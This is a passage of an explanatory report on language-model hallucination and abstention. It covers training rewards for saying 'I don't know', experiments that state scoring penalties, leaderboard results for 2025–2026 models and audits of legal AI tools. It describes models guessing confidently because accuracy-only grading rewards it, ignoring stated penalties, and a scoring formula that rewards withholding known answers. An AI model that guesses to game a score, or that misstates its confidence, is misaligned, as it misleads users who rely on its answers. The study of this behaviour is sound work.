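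### Graders, larger models and new subjects

The reward depends on a grader, and a grader that rejects correct answers discourages the model from answering. When Wei and colleagues kept the reward values the same but replaced the language-model grader with a simple rule-based check, Llama learned to abstain on about 96% of CRAG questions and got essentially none right. Multiple-choice exam questions and mathematics problems with numerical answers avoid much of this problem, but most of what people ask a chatbot is harder to grade.

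The comparisons with right-or-wrong training all use models of at most 8 billion parameters. *TruthRL* also tests larger models, but compares them only with the same models before TruthRL training. For Llama 3.3 70B, averaged over the four question sets, wrong answers fell from 28.6% to 21.0% and accuracy stayed at about 51%. The reduction was larger for the 8B model, which started with many more errors. GPT-5 got about 65% of the same questions right and 28.3% wrong, so the trained Llama 70B made fewer errors but also answered fewer questions correctly.

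Models transfer only part of what they learn about abstaining to new subjects. After training on CRAG with the three-way reward, Llama 3.1 8B got 84.6% of GSM8K mathematics problems right and 12.7% wrong, both slightly better than before training. An older method, which fine-tunes a model to say "I don't know" on questions it failed, did far worse, producing a model that abstained on 91.3% of the mathematics problems.

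The confidence-scoring reward transferred less well. Calibration error was 0.03 on familiar questions and 0.21 on others. Abstain-R1's gains were also smaller on a benchmark it hadn't trained for, where training raised its abstention rate on unanswerable questions from 30.0% to 40.1%, compared with 9.4% to 68.1% on its own test.

Even where the training works as intended, it may disadvantage some users more than others. Zhang and colleagues warn that models tend to perform worse on minority cultures and less widely spoken languages. An agent trained to abstain where it often fails could therefore decline many more questions from people who ask about those cultures and languages.

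## Experiments that tell the model how answers will be scored

Developers can also change the incentive to guess without retraining a model, by writing the scoring rule into the question. In *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues propose adding such rules to the benchmarks developers compete on, because a separate hallucination test has little influence when there are many accuracy scores. WildBench, which grades replies to real users' requests, is the only benchmark in their survey that gives some credit for admitting uncertainty, but even it may favour guessing. "I don't know" may get 3 or 4 points out of 10 for being unhelpful, while a fair response containing hallucinations gets 5 or 6.

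Stating the rule also avoids the need for one penalty in every situation. An invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented weight limit for a lift. Anthropic's safety document for Claude Opus 4.6 uses a "net score" that subtracts one point per wrong answer, which suits only a confidence threshold of 50%. With a stated rule, the same question can appear with different penalties. The wording that Kalai and colleagues tested ends the question with an instruction to abstain if the chance of being right is below, for example, 75%, and a note that abstaining earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer. This is equivalent to an error penalty of 3.

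### A mitigation that accuracy scores count against

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried telling models how their answers would be scored. They used all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The exact OpenAI model is uncertain, because the notes published with the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models"*, list GPT-5.2 instead.

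The experiment compared each model's ordinary answers with those produced by a simple method of reducing hallucination. The model answers each question twice and judges whether its two answers are consistent. If they are, the system returns the first answer, and otherwise it returns "I don't know". The table shows the results on plain questions, first without the consistency check and then with it. All columns except the first are calculated from rounded scores, so they may be off by about a point.

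| | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Wrong among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 1% → 30% | 28% → 13% |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 7% → 44% | 47% → 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 4% → 49% | 49% → 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 33% → 46% | 45% → 37% |

The check removed about two thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude. It also lowered every model's accuracy, by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. The next table shows whether the check helps under different scoring rules. Again, the first figure in each cell is without the check and the second is with it.

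| | Plain question, no penalty | Plain question, penalty of 1 | Rule stated, no penalty | Rule stated, penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

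With a penalty of 1, the check helps whether or not the question mentions the penalty, so the penalty alone changes the conclusion about the check. Stating the penalty also leads the models to avoid some errors without the check. GPT-5's score without the check rose from 0.05 to 0.18, and Grok 4's rose from 0.02 to 0.22.

The gain of one or two points with no penalty came from a different technique from the one that lowered accuracy on plain questions. Abstaining is pointless when errors aren't penalised, so for that condition Kalai and colleagues replaced the check with a step in which the model picked the better of its two answers. The gain therefore doesn't show that abstaining can raise accuracy. It does support stating the scoring rule, because a system can switch techniques like this only if it is given the rule.

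Stating the rule also makes accuracy easier to compare between models. Claude Opus 4.5 was 12 points behind GPT-5 on plain questions, but only 4 points behind when both models were instructed never to abstain. Most of the original gap arose because Claude abstained more often.

This experiment shows a barrier to adopting mitigations, because a method can remove most of a model's errors and still lower its score on an accuracy leaderboard. It doesn't show that benchmarks cause hallucination, since the models' weights stayed the same and the scoring could not have affected what they had learned. The experiment also didn't include any developers choosing between systems. Developers might also reject this method because it takes three calls to the model instead of one.

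### Too little caution when errors are costly

Kalai and colleagues also stated rules equivalent to penalties of 3 and 9, under which a model should answer only if it is more than 75% or 90% confident, respectively. With one exception, the models abstained more each time the threshold rose. But without the consistency check, all four models scored below zero at both penalties, so replying "I don't know" to every question would have scored higher.

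Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, reproduces the scores, which ranged from −0.05 to −0.31 at a penalty of 3 and from −1.01 to −1.50 at a penalty of 9. Gemini 3 Pro had the best score at the lower penalty and the worst at the higher one. Its score of −1.50 implies that it answered between 17% and 25% of all the questions wrongly, even though it was told to abstain if it was less than 90% likely to be right. On plain questions it got 28% wrong.

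A leaderboard that used only the highest penalty would therefore have ranked a program with no knowledge first. This is a good reason to test at several penalties, as Kalai and colleagues recommend, including zero.

### Why a stated penalty has so little effect

Older models had the same weakness. In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, multiple-choice questions from medical exams (MedQA), many school and university subjects (MMLU) and graduate-level science (GPQA). Some prompts stated the scoring and allowed the model to refuse, while others did neither. The table gives average scores when a correct answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8. Refusing every question would have scored 0.

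| | MedQA | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring not stated | −0.62 | −0.41 | −3.66 |
| Scoring stated | −0.57 | −0.36 | −3.47 |
| Scoring stated, task split into three prompts | −0.16 | 0.01 | −1.31 |

Telling the models how answers would be scored helped only slightly. In an extreme test on GPQA, Wu and colleagues gave nothing for a correct answer and deducted a point for a wrong one, so refusing was always at least as good as answering. The models still refused only 6–42% of the questions. When the researchers replaced each question with a pure gamble between four options, with the same payoffs, the models refused 93–99% of the time. They could work out whether a bet was worth taking, but usually failed to do so while also answering a question.

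Using a separate prompt for each step helped much more. The last row of the table shows results with three prompts: the first for an answer, the second for the model's confidence in it, and the third for a decision based on that confidence and the payoffs. Combining the steps in one prompt brought no consistent gain. Reasoning models also benefited from separate prompts. On GPQA with the same penalty, o3-mini scored −1.74 when the prompt simply stated the scoring and −0.52 with the three prompts.

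The models abstained too rarely when the penalty for a wrong answer was large, but too often when it was small. With 8 points for a correct answer and 1 point off for a wrong one, even a blind guess gains points on average, yet the models still refused some questions. Moon describes a similar result from Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues, in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the stated threshold was only 10%.

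Some newer models hardly changed their behavior when told the penalty for a wrong answer. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer would lose them from 0.1 to 100 points. At the highest penalty, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident, but the models still answered almost every question. Telling them to use their own confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference.

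Wang and colleagues then decided for the models when to answer, accepting an answer only if the model's stated confidence was above the threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score at penalties of 10 or more from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. Gemini 3 Flash's score rose from −0.52 to −0.17. Every model tested on that exam still scored below zero, the score it would have received for abstaining on every question. The models' stated confidence was therefore a better guide to when to answer than their own decisions, but it was still far too high. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence averaged 89%, with a calibration error of about 50 points.

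### Wording matters more than the size of the penalty

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the stated payoffs separately for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. They began with 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for an abstention, so answering is worthwhile only above 70% confidence. Whenever the model abstained, they asked for its best guess to find out whether abstaining had avoided an error.

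With these payoffs, the model withheld 48% of the answers that would have been wrong. Raising the penalty to 100 points raises the confidence needed to justify answering to 99.4%, but the model still withheld only 47%. Raising the reward for abstaining from 0.4 to 40 points increased the share to 78%. Abstaining now earned 40 times as much as a correct answer, so the model should never have answered, but it still gave about two thirds of the correct answers it could have given.

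Inviting a model to abstain can have a larger effect than any of these numbers. When Zong and colleagues told models to reply "I don't know" if they were uncertain, without mentioning points, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama 3 8B only 0.2%.

Moon separated the two influences by testing Kalai and colleagues' wording with and without the extra line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows average abstention rates on 500 questions for 12 open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, from four model families at three training stages each.

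| | Threshold of 50% | Threshold of 75% | Threshold of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated rule alone | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Stated rule and the extra line | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The extra line more than tripled abstention, while the stricter threshold slightly reduced it. With the extra line, abstention was around 92% and had little room to rise, but the stricter threshold didn't raise it without the line either, when there was plenty of room. Other changes in wording also affected abstention. At the 75% threshold, two paraphrases of the rule produced rates of 35% and 10%, while permission to say "I don't know" with no threshold produced 55%. On an average of 13.5% of questions, a model declined to answer at one threshold but answered at a stricter one, which is inconsistent with the rule if its confidence stayed the same.

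Poor self-knowledge can't fully explain this. In another test, Moon showed each model its own answer, stated a probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give the answer. On a scale where 0 means the threshold had no effect and 1 means the model followed it exactly, the 12 models averaged 0.04. The average rose to 0.18 when the prompt described the choice without a real question, much as Wu and colleagues had found with gambles.

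The four frontier models in *Nature* did abstain more as the threshold rose. The studies may differ because Moon's models are small, although Wang and colleagues found almost no response in some fairly capable models. Wording could also explain part of the difference. Wang and colleagues described points lost for errors, while the rule in *Nature* included a direct instruction to abstain and a reward for abstaining, the kind of reward that affected GPT-5 mini most. However, Kalai and colleagues report that a small trial with error penalties gave similar results.

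Software outside the model can apply the threshold more consistently. Moon asked each model whether its answer was true, used questions with known answers to convert that response into a probability, and kept only the answers whose probability was above the threshold. The 12 models then answered 46%, 17% and 4% of questions at the three thresholds, and at the 50% threshold all of them scored better than with the extra line. The conversion didn't always work on a different set of questions. When Moon fitted it on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA at the 75% threshold, the result was worse than abstaining on every question.

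### When nobody states the rule

Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely specify a confidence threshold, so questions without one are closer to ordinary use. They suggest that tests using such questions, with penalties suited to each context, could measure whether a model recognises how serious an error would be. A company could write a threshold into its product's hidden instructions, but no single threshold suits a general assistant, which answers questions about both acronyms and lifts.

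GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors than o4-mini on plain questions, but almost as many when the instructions told both to guess. Stating the scoring rule made the comparison of their knowledge fairer, but a test that always stated it could miss the difference that matters most to someone who simply asks a question.

A related objection is that a model trained on stated scoring rules might learn to be cautious only when it sees them. Kalai and colleagues consider it an advantage that a model can tell the two situations apart, because people also guess more in exams than in everyday life. But a model could learn the opposite pattern, being careful in tests that state a penalty and guessing in conversations that don't.

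One of Moon's experiments shows that a model can learn to abstain when a question states the scoring rule without abstaining more when no rule is stated. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to follow the rule at thresholds of 50% and 90%, and to answer every question that stated no rule. At a threshold of 75%, which was not used in training, the model answered only 1% of questions. When no rule was stated, it abstained about 7 percentage points less often than before training. Moon trained the model to treat the two kinds of question differently, so the result doesn't show that the difference would arise without such training, but the training on stated rules didn't prevent it.

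The learned caution was also fragile. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised the share of questions the model answered from 1% to over 90%, though the 75% rule was still there. The same request had raised the original model's share from 38% to 97%, so the training had failed to remove an existing weakness. A second version, trained at four thresholds, answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but the request still made it answer 93% of them. This was a light form of training on one small model, and a single run on Qwen2.5 7B gave better results at the unseen threshold.

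Developers could check for this problem by testing each question with and without the rule and penalizing errors in both versions. A model that had learned to be cautious only when the rule is announced would do well with the rule and badly without it.

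## Benchmark scores of released models, 2025 to 2026

Released models' benchmark scores can test the argument about incentives only if it is clear what the scoring rewarded. In September 2025 it almost always rewarded guessing. Kalai and colleagues surveyed ten benchmarks, including GPQA, Humanity's Last Exam and the software test SWE-bench. Nine graded answers only as right or wrong, and only WildBench gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Since then at least one prominent leaderboard has started to penalise wrong guesses, though only in a small part of its score.

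### How much of a leading index penalises guessing

Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into one number, its Intelligence Index. The version that Jackson and colleagues described in November 2025 had ten tests, and none gave credit for abstaining. Version 4.0, in use by March 2026, added the company's own AA-Omniscience, which penalises errors. VentureBeat called it perhaps the most revealing of the new tests.

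In version 5.0.1 of the index, Artificial Analysis gives AA-Omniscience a weight of 15%. Accuracy accounts for 10%, and the other 5% is one minus the "hallucination rate", which is the guess rate. The test therefore contributes

10 × accuracy + 5 × (1 − guess rate)

points to an index that runs to 100. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, launched in October 2026, got about 58% of the questions right and 5% wrong, and earned roughly 10.3 points. Suppose it had guessed on the remaining 37% and got a fifth of those guesses right. Its accuracy would have risen to 65%, but its guess rate would have gone to 100% and its contribution would have dropped to 6.5 points. If the whole 15% depended on accuracy, the same guessing would have gained it a point.

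The exact incentive depends on the model. If N is the share of questions a model does not get right and H is its guess rate, one more guess helps on average only when its chance of being right is above

1 / (2N + 1 − H)

For Carbon that threshold is about 58%, slightly stricter than the threshold set by an error penalty of 1. The formula can lower a very accurate model's score for answering one more question correctly. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 gets about 79 of every 100 questions right and 12 wrong, and it declines or only partly answers the other 9. If it correctly answered one of those nine, its guess rate would rise from 12/21 to 12/20, because there would be one fewer question it failed to get right. The higher guess rate would lower its index score by 0.14 points, while the extra correct answer would raise it by only 0.10. The index therefore slightly rewards Fable 5.2 for withholding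 answers it knows, which is a flaw in using the guess rate as a score.

With the weights above, AA-Omniscience puts Carbon 1.2 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, whose guess rate is 50%. If the same 15% weight went to accuracy alone, Opus 5.5 would be about 1.1 points ahead. Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, described Carbon as "narrowly beating" Opus 5.5, so the penalty for guessing may have decided which model came first.

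The other eight tests make up 85% of the index, and most of them still grade answers the way the 2025 survey found. The prompt for HLE-Diamond, a revised version of Humanity's Last Exam, asks the model how confident it is, but the score depends only on whether the answer is right. The two Terminal-Bench tests grade each task as pass or fail. FrontierCode 2.0, the coding test with the largest weight, scores a change to a program against a list of criteria, but gives zero if the change fails any essential one. AutomationBench-AA, which has a weight of 5%, comes closest to an error penalty. It tests agents on office tasks and gives zero to an agent that breaks something it should have left alone, as well as to one that does nothing. An agent that has safely completed 60% of a task, and could reach 80% with a risky further step, should take that step only if it is more than 75% sure of doing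 no damage.

Artificial Analysis also runs a legal test, outside the index, in which any material hallucination reduces a piece of work's score to zero, even if the work meets every other criterion. For Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic already used a net score, which penalises errors. Some grading has therefore changed, and developers competing for first place now have some reason to care about abstention.

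### How AA-Omniscience works

The original test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software, science and the humanities. An automated system built on GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative sources, then revised or removed any that were ambiguous or too easy. Each question had one short answer. For example, one question asked for the energy content of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer was 24.8, while "25" counted as partly correct and "28.0" as wrong.

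Models answer without search or other tools, so retrieval cannot explain any difference between their scores. The instructions tell them to admit when they don't know the answer, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer", but don't mention points or a confidence threshold. The experiments with stated rules showed that an invitation to abstain can affect a model more than the size of the penalty does, so a model that abstains readily here may abstain less when a user asks a question without such an invitation.

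A second model grades the responses and is more lenient about hedging than the SimpleQA grader. In one of its worked examples, a response that admits to not knowing who proposed a thought experiment and then offers two possible philosophers counts as not attempted.

The main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to an error penalty of 1. When the test launched, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a program that declined every question, and therefore scored zero, would have ranked fourth. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could halve the penalty. They also found that larger open models tended to be more accurate but did not consistently have lower guess rates, so knowledge and willingness to abstain can vary separately.

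### Scores on the original questions

The table shows how eight models did on the original question set between November 2025 and September 2026. Many of the figures are calculated from published scores and rates, so they may be off by a point or two. "Neither" covers abstentions and partly correct answers.

| | Correct | Wrong | Neither | Guess rate | Wrong among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
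| OpenAI: GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | 56% |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% | 86% | 39% |
| OpenAI: GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 38% | 3% | 92% | 39% |
| OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 19% | 18% | 51% | 23% |
| Google: Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 39% | 6% | 87% | 41% |
| Google: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 23% | 49% | 29% |
| Google: Gemini 4 Argon | 50% | 8% | 42% | 15% | 13% |
| Anthropic: Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 46% |

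OpenAI's models at first became more accurate without guessing less often. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, accuracy rose by 20 points and wrong answers fell by about 11, but the guess rate rose to 92%. In spring 2026, Artificial Analysis listed GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, but its net score was only 20 because it answered almost every question.

The trend reversed with GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that it hallucinates "half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol" and stressed that accuracy had also risen by four points. Both claims are true. For every hundred questions, however, Astra gave 19 fewer wrong answers than Sol, 4 more correct ones and 15 more that were neither, so the gain in accuracy accounts for only about a fifth of the reduction in errors.

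Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview abstained more often than Gemini 3 Pro but was no more accurate. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reported a 38-point fall in the guess rate between the two. Combined with the net scores that Artificial Analysis listed in March, 16 for the older model and 33 for the newer, this implies that both got about 55% right and that the newer one made 17 fewer errors per hundred questions.

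Argon took this further but lost some accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) puts its accuracy five points below Gemini 3.1 Pro's and 13 below Astra's, so it would have looked like a step backwards on an accuracy leaderboard. With an error penalty of 1, Argon scored 42, close to Astra's 43. The same article names lower hallucination as one of two reasons for Argon's gain on the overall index.

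### Version 1.1 and the 4% figures

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. The company removed the questions that most models now get right and the 600 it had published, corrected questions with errors or ambiguities, and added new ones. It also changed the grading model but kept the definition of the hallucination rate, so *AA-Omniscience v1.1* still reports the guess rate.

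With the new questions, Argon's guess rate fell from 15% to 4%, though the model was the same, while Astra's fell only from 51% to 50%. One likely reason is that a model that answers only when confident makes few real mistakes, so faulty questions and grading errors would account for many of the mistakes recorded against it. Correcting them would lower Argon's rate a great deal but hardly affect a model that guesses often. This explanation is an inference, because Artificial Analysis does not break down the change. It does warn that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, and a chart that joined them would wrongly show a large improvement in Argon.

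The next table gives version 1.1 results, again partly calculated from rounded figures.

| | Correct | Wrong | Neither | Guess rate | Wrong among answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 13% |

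Carbon's 11% hallucination rate comes from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), which tested it with high reasoning effort. Soon afterwards, *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) described 4.2% as the lowest rate of any model that answered at least 45% of questions correctly. The benchmark's page lists 4% for Carbon at medium effort, so 4.2% is almost certainly the medium-effort result. The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions Carbon did not answer correctly, not among all its answers.

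Fable 5.2 has the highest guess rate in the table and also the highest net score, 67 against 54 for Carbon. It answers so many more questions correctly that it loses fewer points from its 12 errors per hundred questions than Carbon does by declining to answer. The ranking depends on the penalty for errors. At 3 points per error, Fable 5.2, Carbon and Argon would all score between about 40 and 45. At 9 points, Argon would lead with about 29, Carbon would have about 16, and Fable 5.2 would be well below zero. The same results could therefore reasonably lead to different choices of model for casual questions and for drug doses.

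Positive scores at those penalties are new. In February 2026, Gemini 3 Pro scored below zero at both penalties when Kalai and colleagues stated the rule. They used SimpleQA questions, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable, but Google's latest models are clearly much more selective about what they answer.

As with Claude 4.5 Haiku, a model can have a low guess rate and still know very little. LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, has the third-lowest rate on version 1.1, at 8%. In September, Artificial Analysis ranked the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B first, at 1%. Models of this size store few expert facts, so they can only reach such rates by declining to answer most questions.

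### What developers report about their own models

Developers' own tests use different questions and definitions. In April 2025, OpenAI's safety document for o3 and o4-mini gave results on PersonQA, an internal set of questions about public figures. OpenAI's earlier reasoning model, o1, had 47% accuracy and a 16% hallucination rate, compared with 59% and 33% for o3 and 36% and 48% for o4-mini. OpenAI attributed o3's increase in both correct and incorrect claims to its making more claims overall. This result did much to spread the idea that reasoning models hallucinate more.

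Four months later, the GPT-5 system card reported error rates on prompts typical of ChatGPT use, with web browsing switched on. At least one major factual error appeared in 4.8% of responses from gpt-5-thinking and 11.6% from gpt-5-main, which answers without extended reasoning. The rates for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 22.0% and 20.6%. The two GPT-5 versions were trained separately, so the gap between them may not come from reasoning alone. The gap between o3 and gpt-5-thinking is even larger, although both models reason and both could browse.

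OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 gave the model a hallucination rate of 4.2%, compared with 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compared archived copies of the post and found that the rates had changed to 2% and 9.4% within hours, then changed back. OpenAI replied that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run. Variation of that size is large relative to Astra's reported rate of 4.2%.

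Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, told Forlini that the system card gives barely any details of this test and omits even the number of questions. Outsiders therefore can't tell how many responses were abstentions. According to the same launch post, its scores are the best a model reached at any effort setting. That choice can change a hallucination rate a lot. Carbon's was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

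Astra's rates of 4.2% on OpenAI's test and 51% on AA-Omniscience, both from the same month, are compatible because AA-Omniscience selects hard questions and calculates the rate only over questions the model fails to answer correctly. Astra makes about two thirds fewer errors than Sol on OpenAI's test and half as many on the original AA-Omniscience questions.

### Better methods or new incentives?

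The recent low hallucination rates have two possible explanations. If retrieval, preference tuning and reasoning are enough even when grading rewards guessing, errors should fall mainly because models know more or reason better. Accuracy would then rise, with no particular reason to expect more abstentions. If developers have instead responded to tests that penalise errors, abstentions should replace wrong answers, and accuracy should stay flat or fall slightly. This change should also follow the rise of those tests and be larger on them than on tests without a penalty.

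OpenAI's releases up to GPT-5.6 Sol fit the first prediction quite well. Accuracy rose and errors fell, while the model guessed on nearly everything it didn't know. But it still answered 38% of the questions wrongly, so better methods were hardly enough. Google's releases fit the second prediction better. Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced errors with abstentions. Argon did too, but its accuracy fell as well, which makes little sense for a developer that cares only about right-or-wrong scores. Astra also mostly fits the second prediction. Fable 5.2 is harder to place, since it makes few errors mainly because it knows so many of the answers, and it still guesses wrong on more than half of the rest.

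The timing gives some support to the view that grading incentives affect how often models guess. Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience with the argument that unpenalised errors encourage models and laboratories to attempt every question. The test then entered the main index, and by autumn 2026 low hallucination was a selling point in headlines. Some results fit this view less well. GPT-5.6 Sol had a guess rate of 92% when the test was already part of the index, a year after OpenAI researchers had helped publish the case against such guessing. Claude 4.1 Opus and GPT-5-mini abstained often before AA-Omniscience existed. Some developers evidently had other reasons to train for abstention, such as customer complaints or internal tests, and a public penalty didn't immediately lead all developers to do so.

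No developer has published a comparison of two versions of one large model, trained with and without a reward for abstaining, which would show whether that reward reduces guessing. Between releases, companies change the model's size, its data, the instructions to raters and the training reward all at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro could have become more cautious because of a three-way reward, raters who marked down invented facts, or something else, and the scores would look the same in each case. Retrieval can't explain the AA-Omniscience results, because no model could search. Reasoning alone probably doesn't explain low guess rates either, since models that reason at length have guess rates from 4% to 92%.

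Effort settings come closer to a controlled comparison, because they change how long one model reasons without changing its weights, but the effect still differs between models. Carbon's guess rate nearly triples from medium to high effort, as Zhao and colleagues' results for several older models would suggest. Fable 5.2 gains about two points of accuracy between its high and maximum settings, while its share of wrong answers stays at 12 or 13%.

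The most useful evidence would come from tests that neither penalise errors nor invite models to abstain. Models like Carbon should still decline to answer some questions on these tests if they have become generally better at recognising what they don't know, but should guess if they have only learned to be careful when the prompt mentions that errors are bad. HLE-Diamond already collects a confidence score with each of its 1,000 answers, so Artificial Analysis could publish how often the leading models are confidently wrong on it without running any new questions.

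## Errors found in products people use

Testers usually run SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience without search, but many products people use add retrieval to preference-tuned models, which are increasingly also trained to reason. Independent audits of such products, mostly in law or news, have found many errors, though the error rates depend heavily on which questions the auditors asked.

### Legal research tools in 2024

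In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three products that retrieve legal documents before answering: Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters. The researchers publicly registered their 202 questions before the test, so they couldn't select the ones the tools failed. Eighty were general legal questions, including some from bar exam courses, and 70 concerned rules that had changed or that differ between courts. Thirty asked for simple facts, and 22 rested on a mistaken premise.

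The researchers graded every answer by hand. An answer counted as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claims, so the rate combines both kinds of error. Refusals and correct answers without citations counted as incomplete. The table's last column, calculated from the others, leaves out incomplete answers.

| | Accurate | Hallucinated | Incomplete | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
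|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 17% | 18% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 33% | 25% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 17% | 62% | 46% |

Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on the same share of questions, but a lawyer had much better reason to trust an answer from Lexis+ AI. Ask Practical Law AI searches only articles by Thomson Reuters' lawyers, so it often had no suitable source for an answer.

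GPT-4 without retrieval hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to AI for Lawyers' *Trust But Verify*. The comparison probably overstates the benefit of retrieval, because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary". Westlaw's tool also appears to have run on GPT-4, and its rate was only ten percentage points lower. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI, which gave it more chances to make an error.

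### How the vendors responded

LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A citation can meet that standard by linking to a real document, even if the document contradicts the answer. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it named a real case that another judge had decided. After the study came out, LexisNexis (2024) repeated its promise and presented the results as evidence that its product was better than its competitors'.

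LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding that AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reported that Thomson Reuters first objected that Stanford researchers had used Ask Practical Law AI for research into cases and statutes, which was "not its intended use". The company had turned down three requests for access to Westlaw's tool. It granted access after the first results appeared, and Westlaw's tool hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

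Mike Dahn, who ran Westlaw's product management, replied for Thomson Reuters that the tool was about 90% accurate in internal tests based on how customers use it. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a third settled disagreements. He suggested that the study included types of questions that customers rarely or never ask.

Both sets of results may be right. The researchers made their questions hard on purpose and didn't claim to estimate the error rate in everyday use. But Thomson Reuters kept its test data private, so nobody outside the company could check the 90% figure.

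### Later evidence on legal tools

The products have changed a lot since then. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) notes that the study predates both Lexis's Protégé and Westlaw's CoCounsel, which came out in 2025. *From Process to Evidence*, a survey from July 2026, finds that evaluations of legal AI are published slowly while the field changes rapidly.

Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), the main later audit, tested three specialised tools, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers on 200 US legal research questions. The four AI products scored within four points of each other, according to LawNext's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), so the specialised tools had little overall advantage over a general chatbot. Alexi, one of the vendors, reported 80% accuracy for its own tool and 71% for the lawyers. The Stanford study had no human baseline,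 so it is hard to tell from its results whether the tools make legal research more or less reliable.

Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis were missing from the published results. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part and then didn't want its results made public. If vendors can withdraw after seeing their scores, the published scores will tend to overstate how well the market as a whole performs.

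Researchers have also built their own legal question-answering systems with newer models. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, GPT-5 with a keyword search answered questions about the European Union's data protection law. On average, only 1.5% of its claims lacked support in the evidence, but each answer made about 18 claims, so 20% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim. On questions about a national civil code, 8% of answers contained at least one.

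Much of the public evidence about errors in current commercial products comes from court rulings. In *United States v. Farris*, in April 2026, a US appeals court criticised a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with CoCounsel. The brief cited real cases but contained false quotations and misleading arguments. In October, another federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). These rulings show that such errors still reach courts, but not how often the tools make them.

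### News questions and ordinary use

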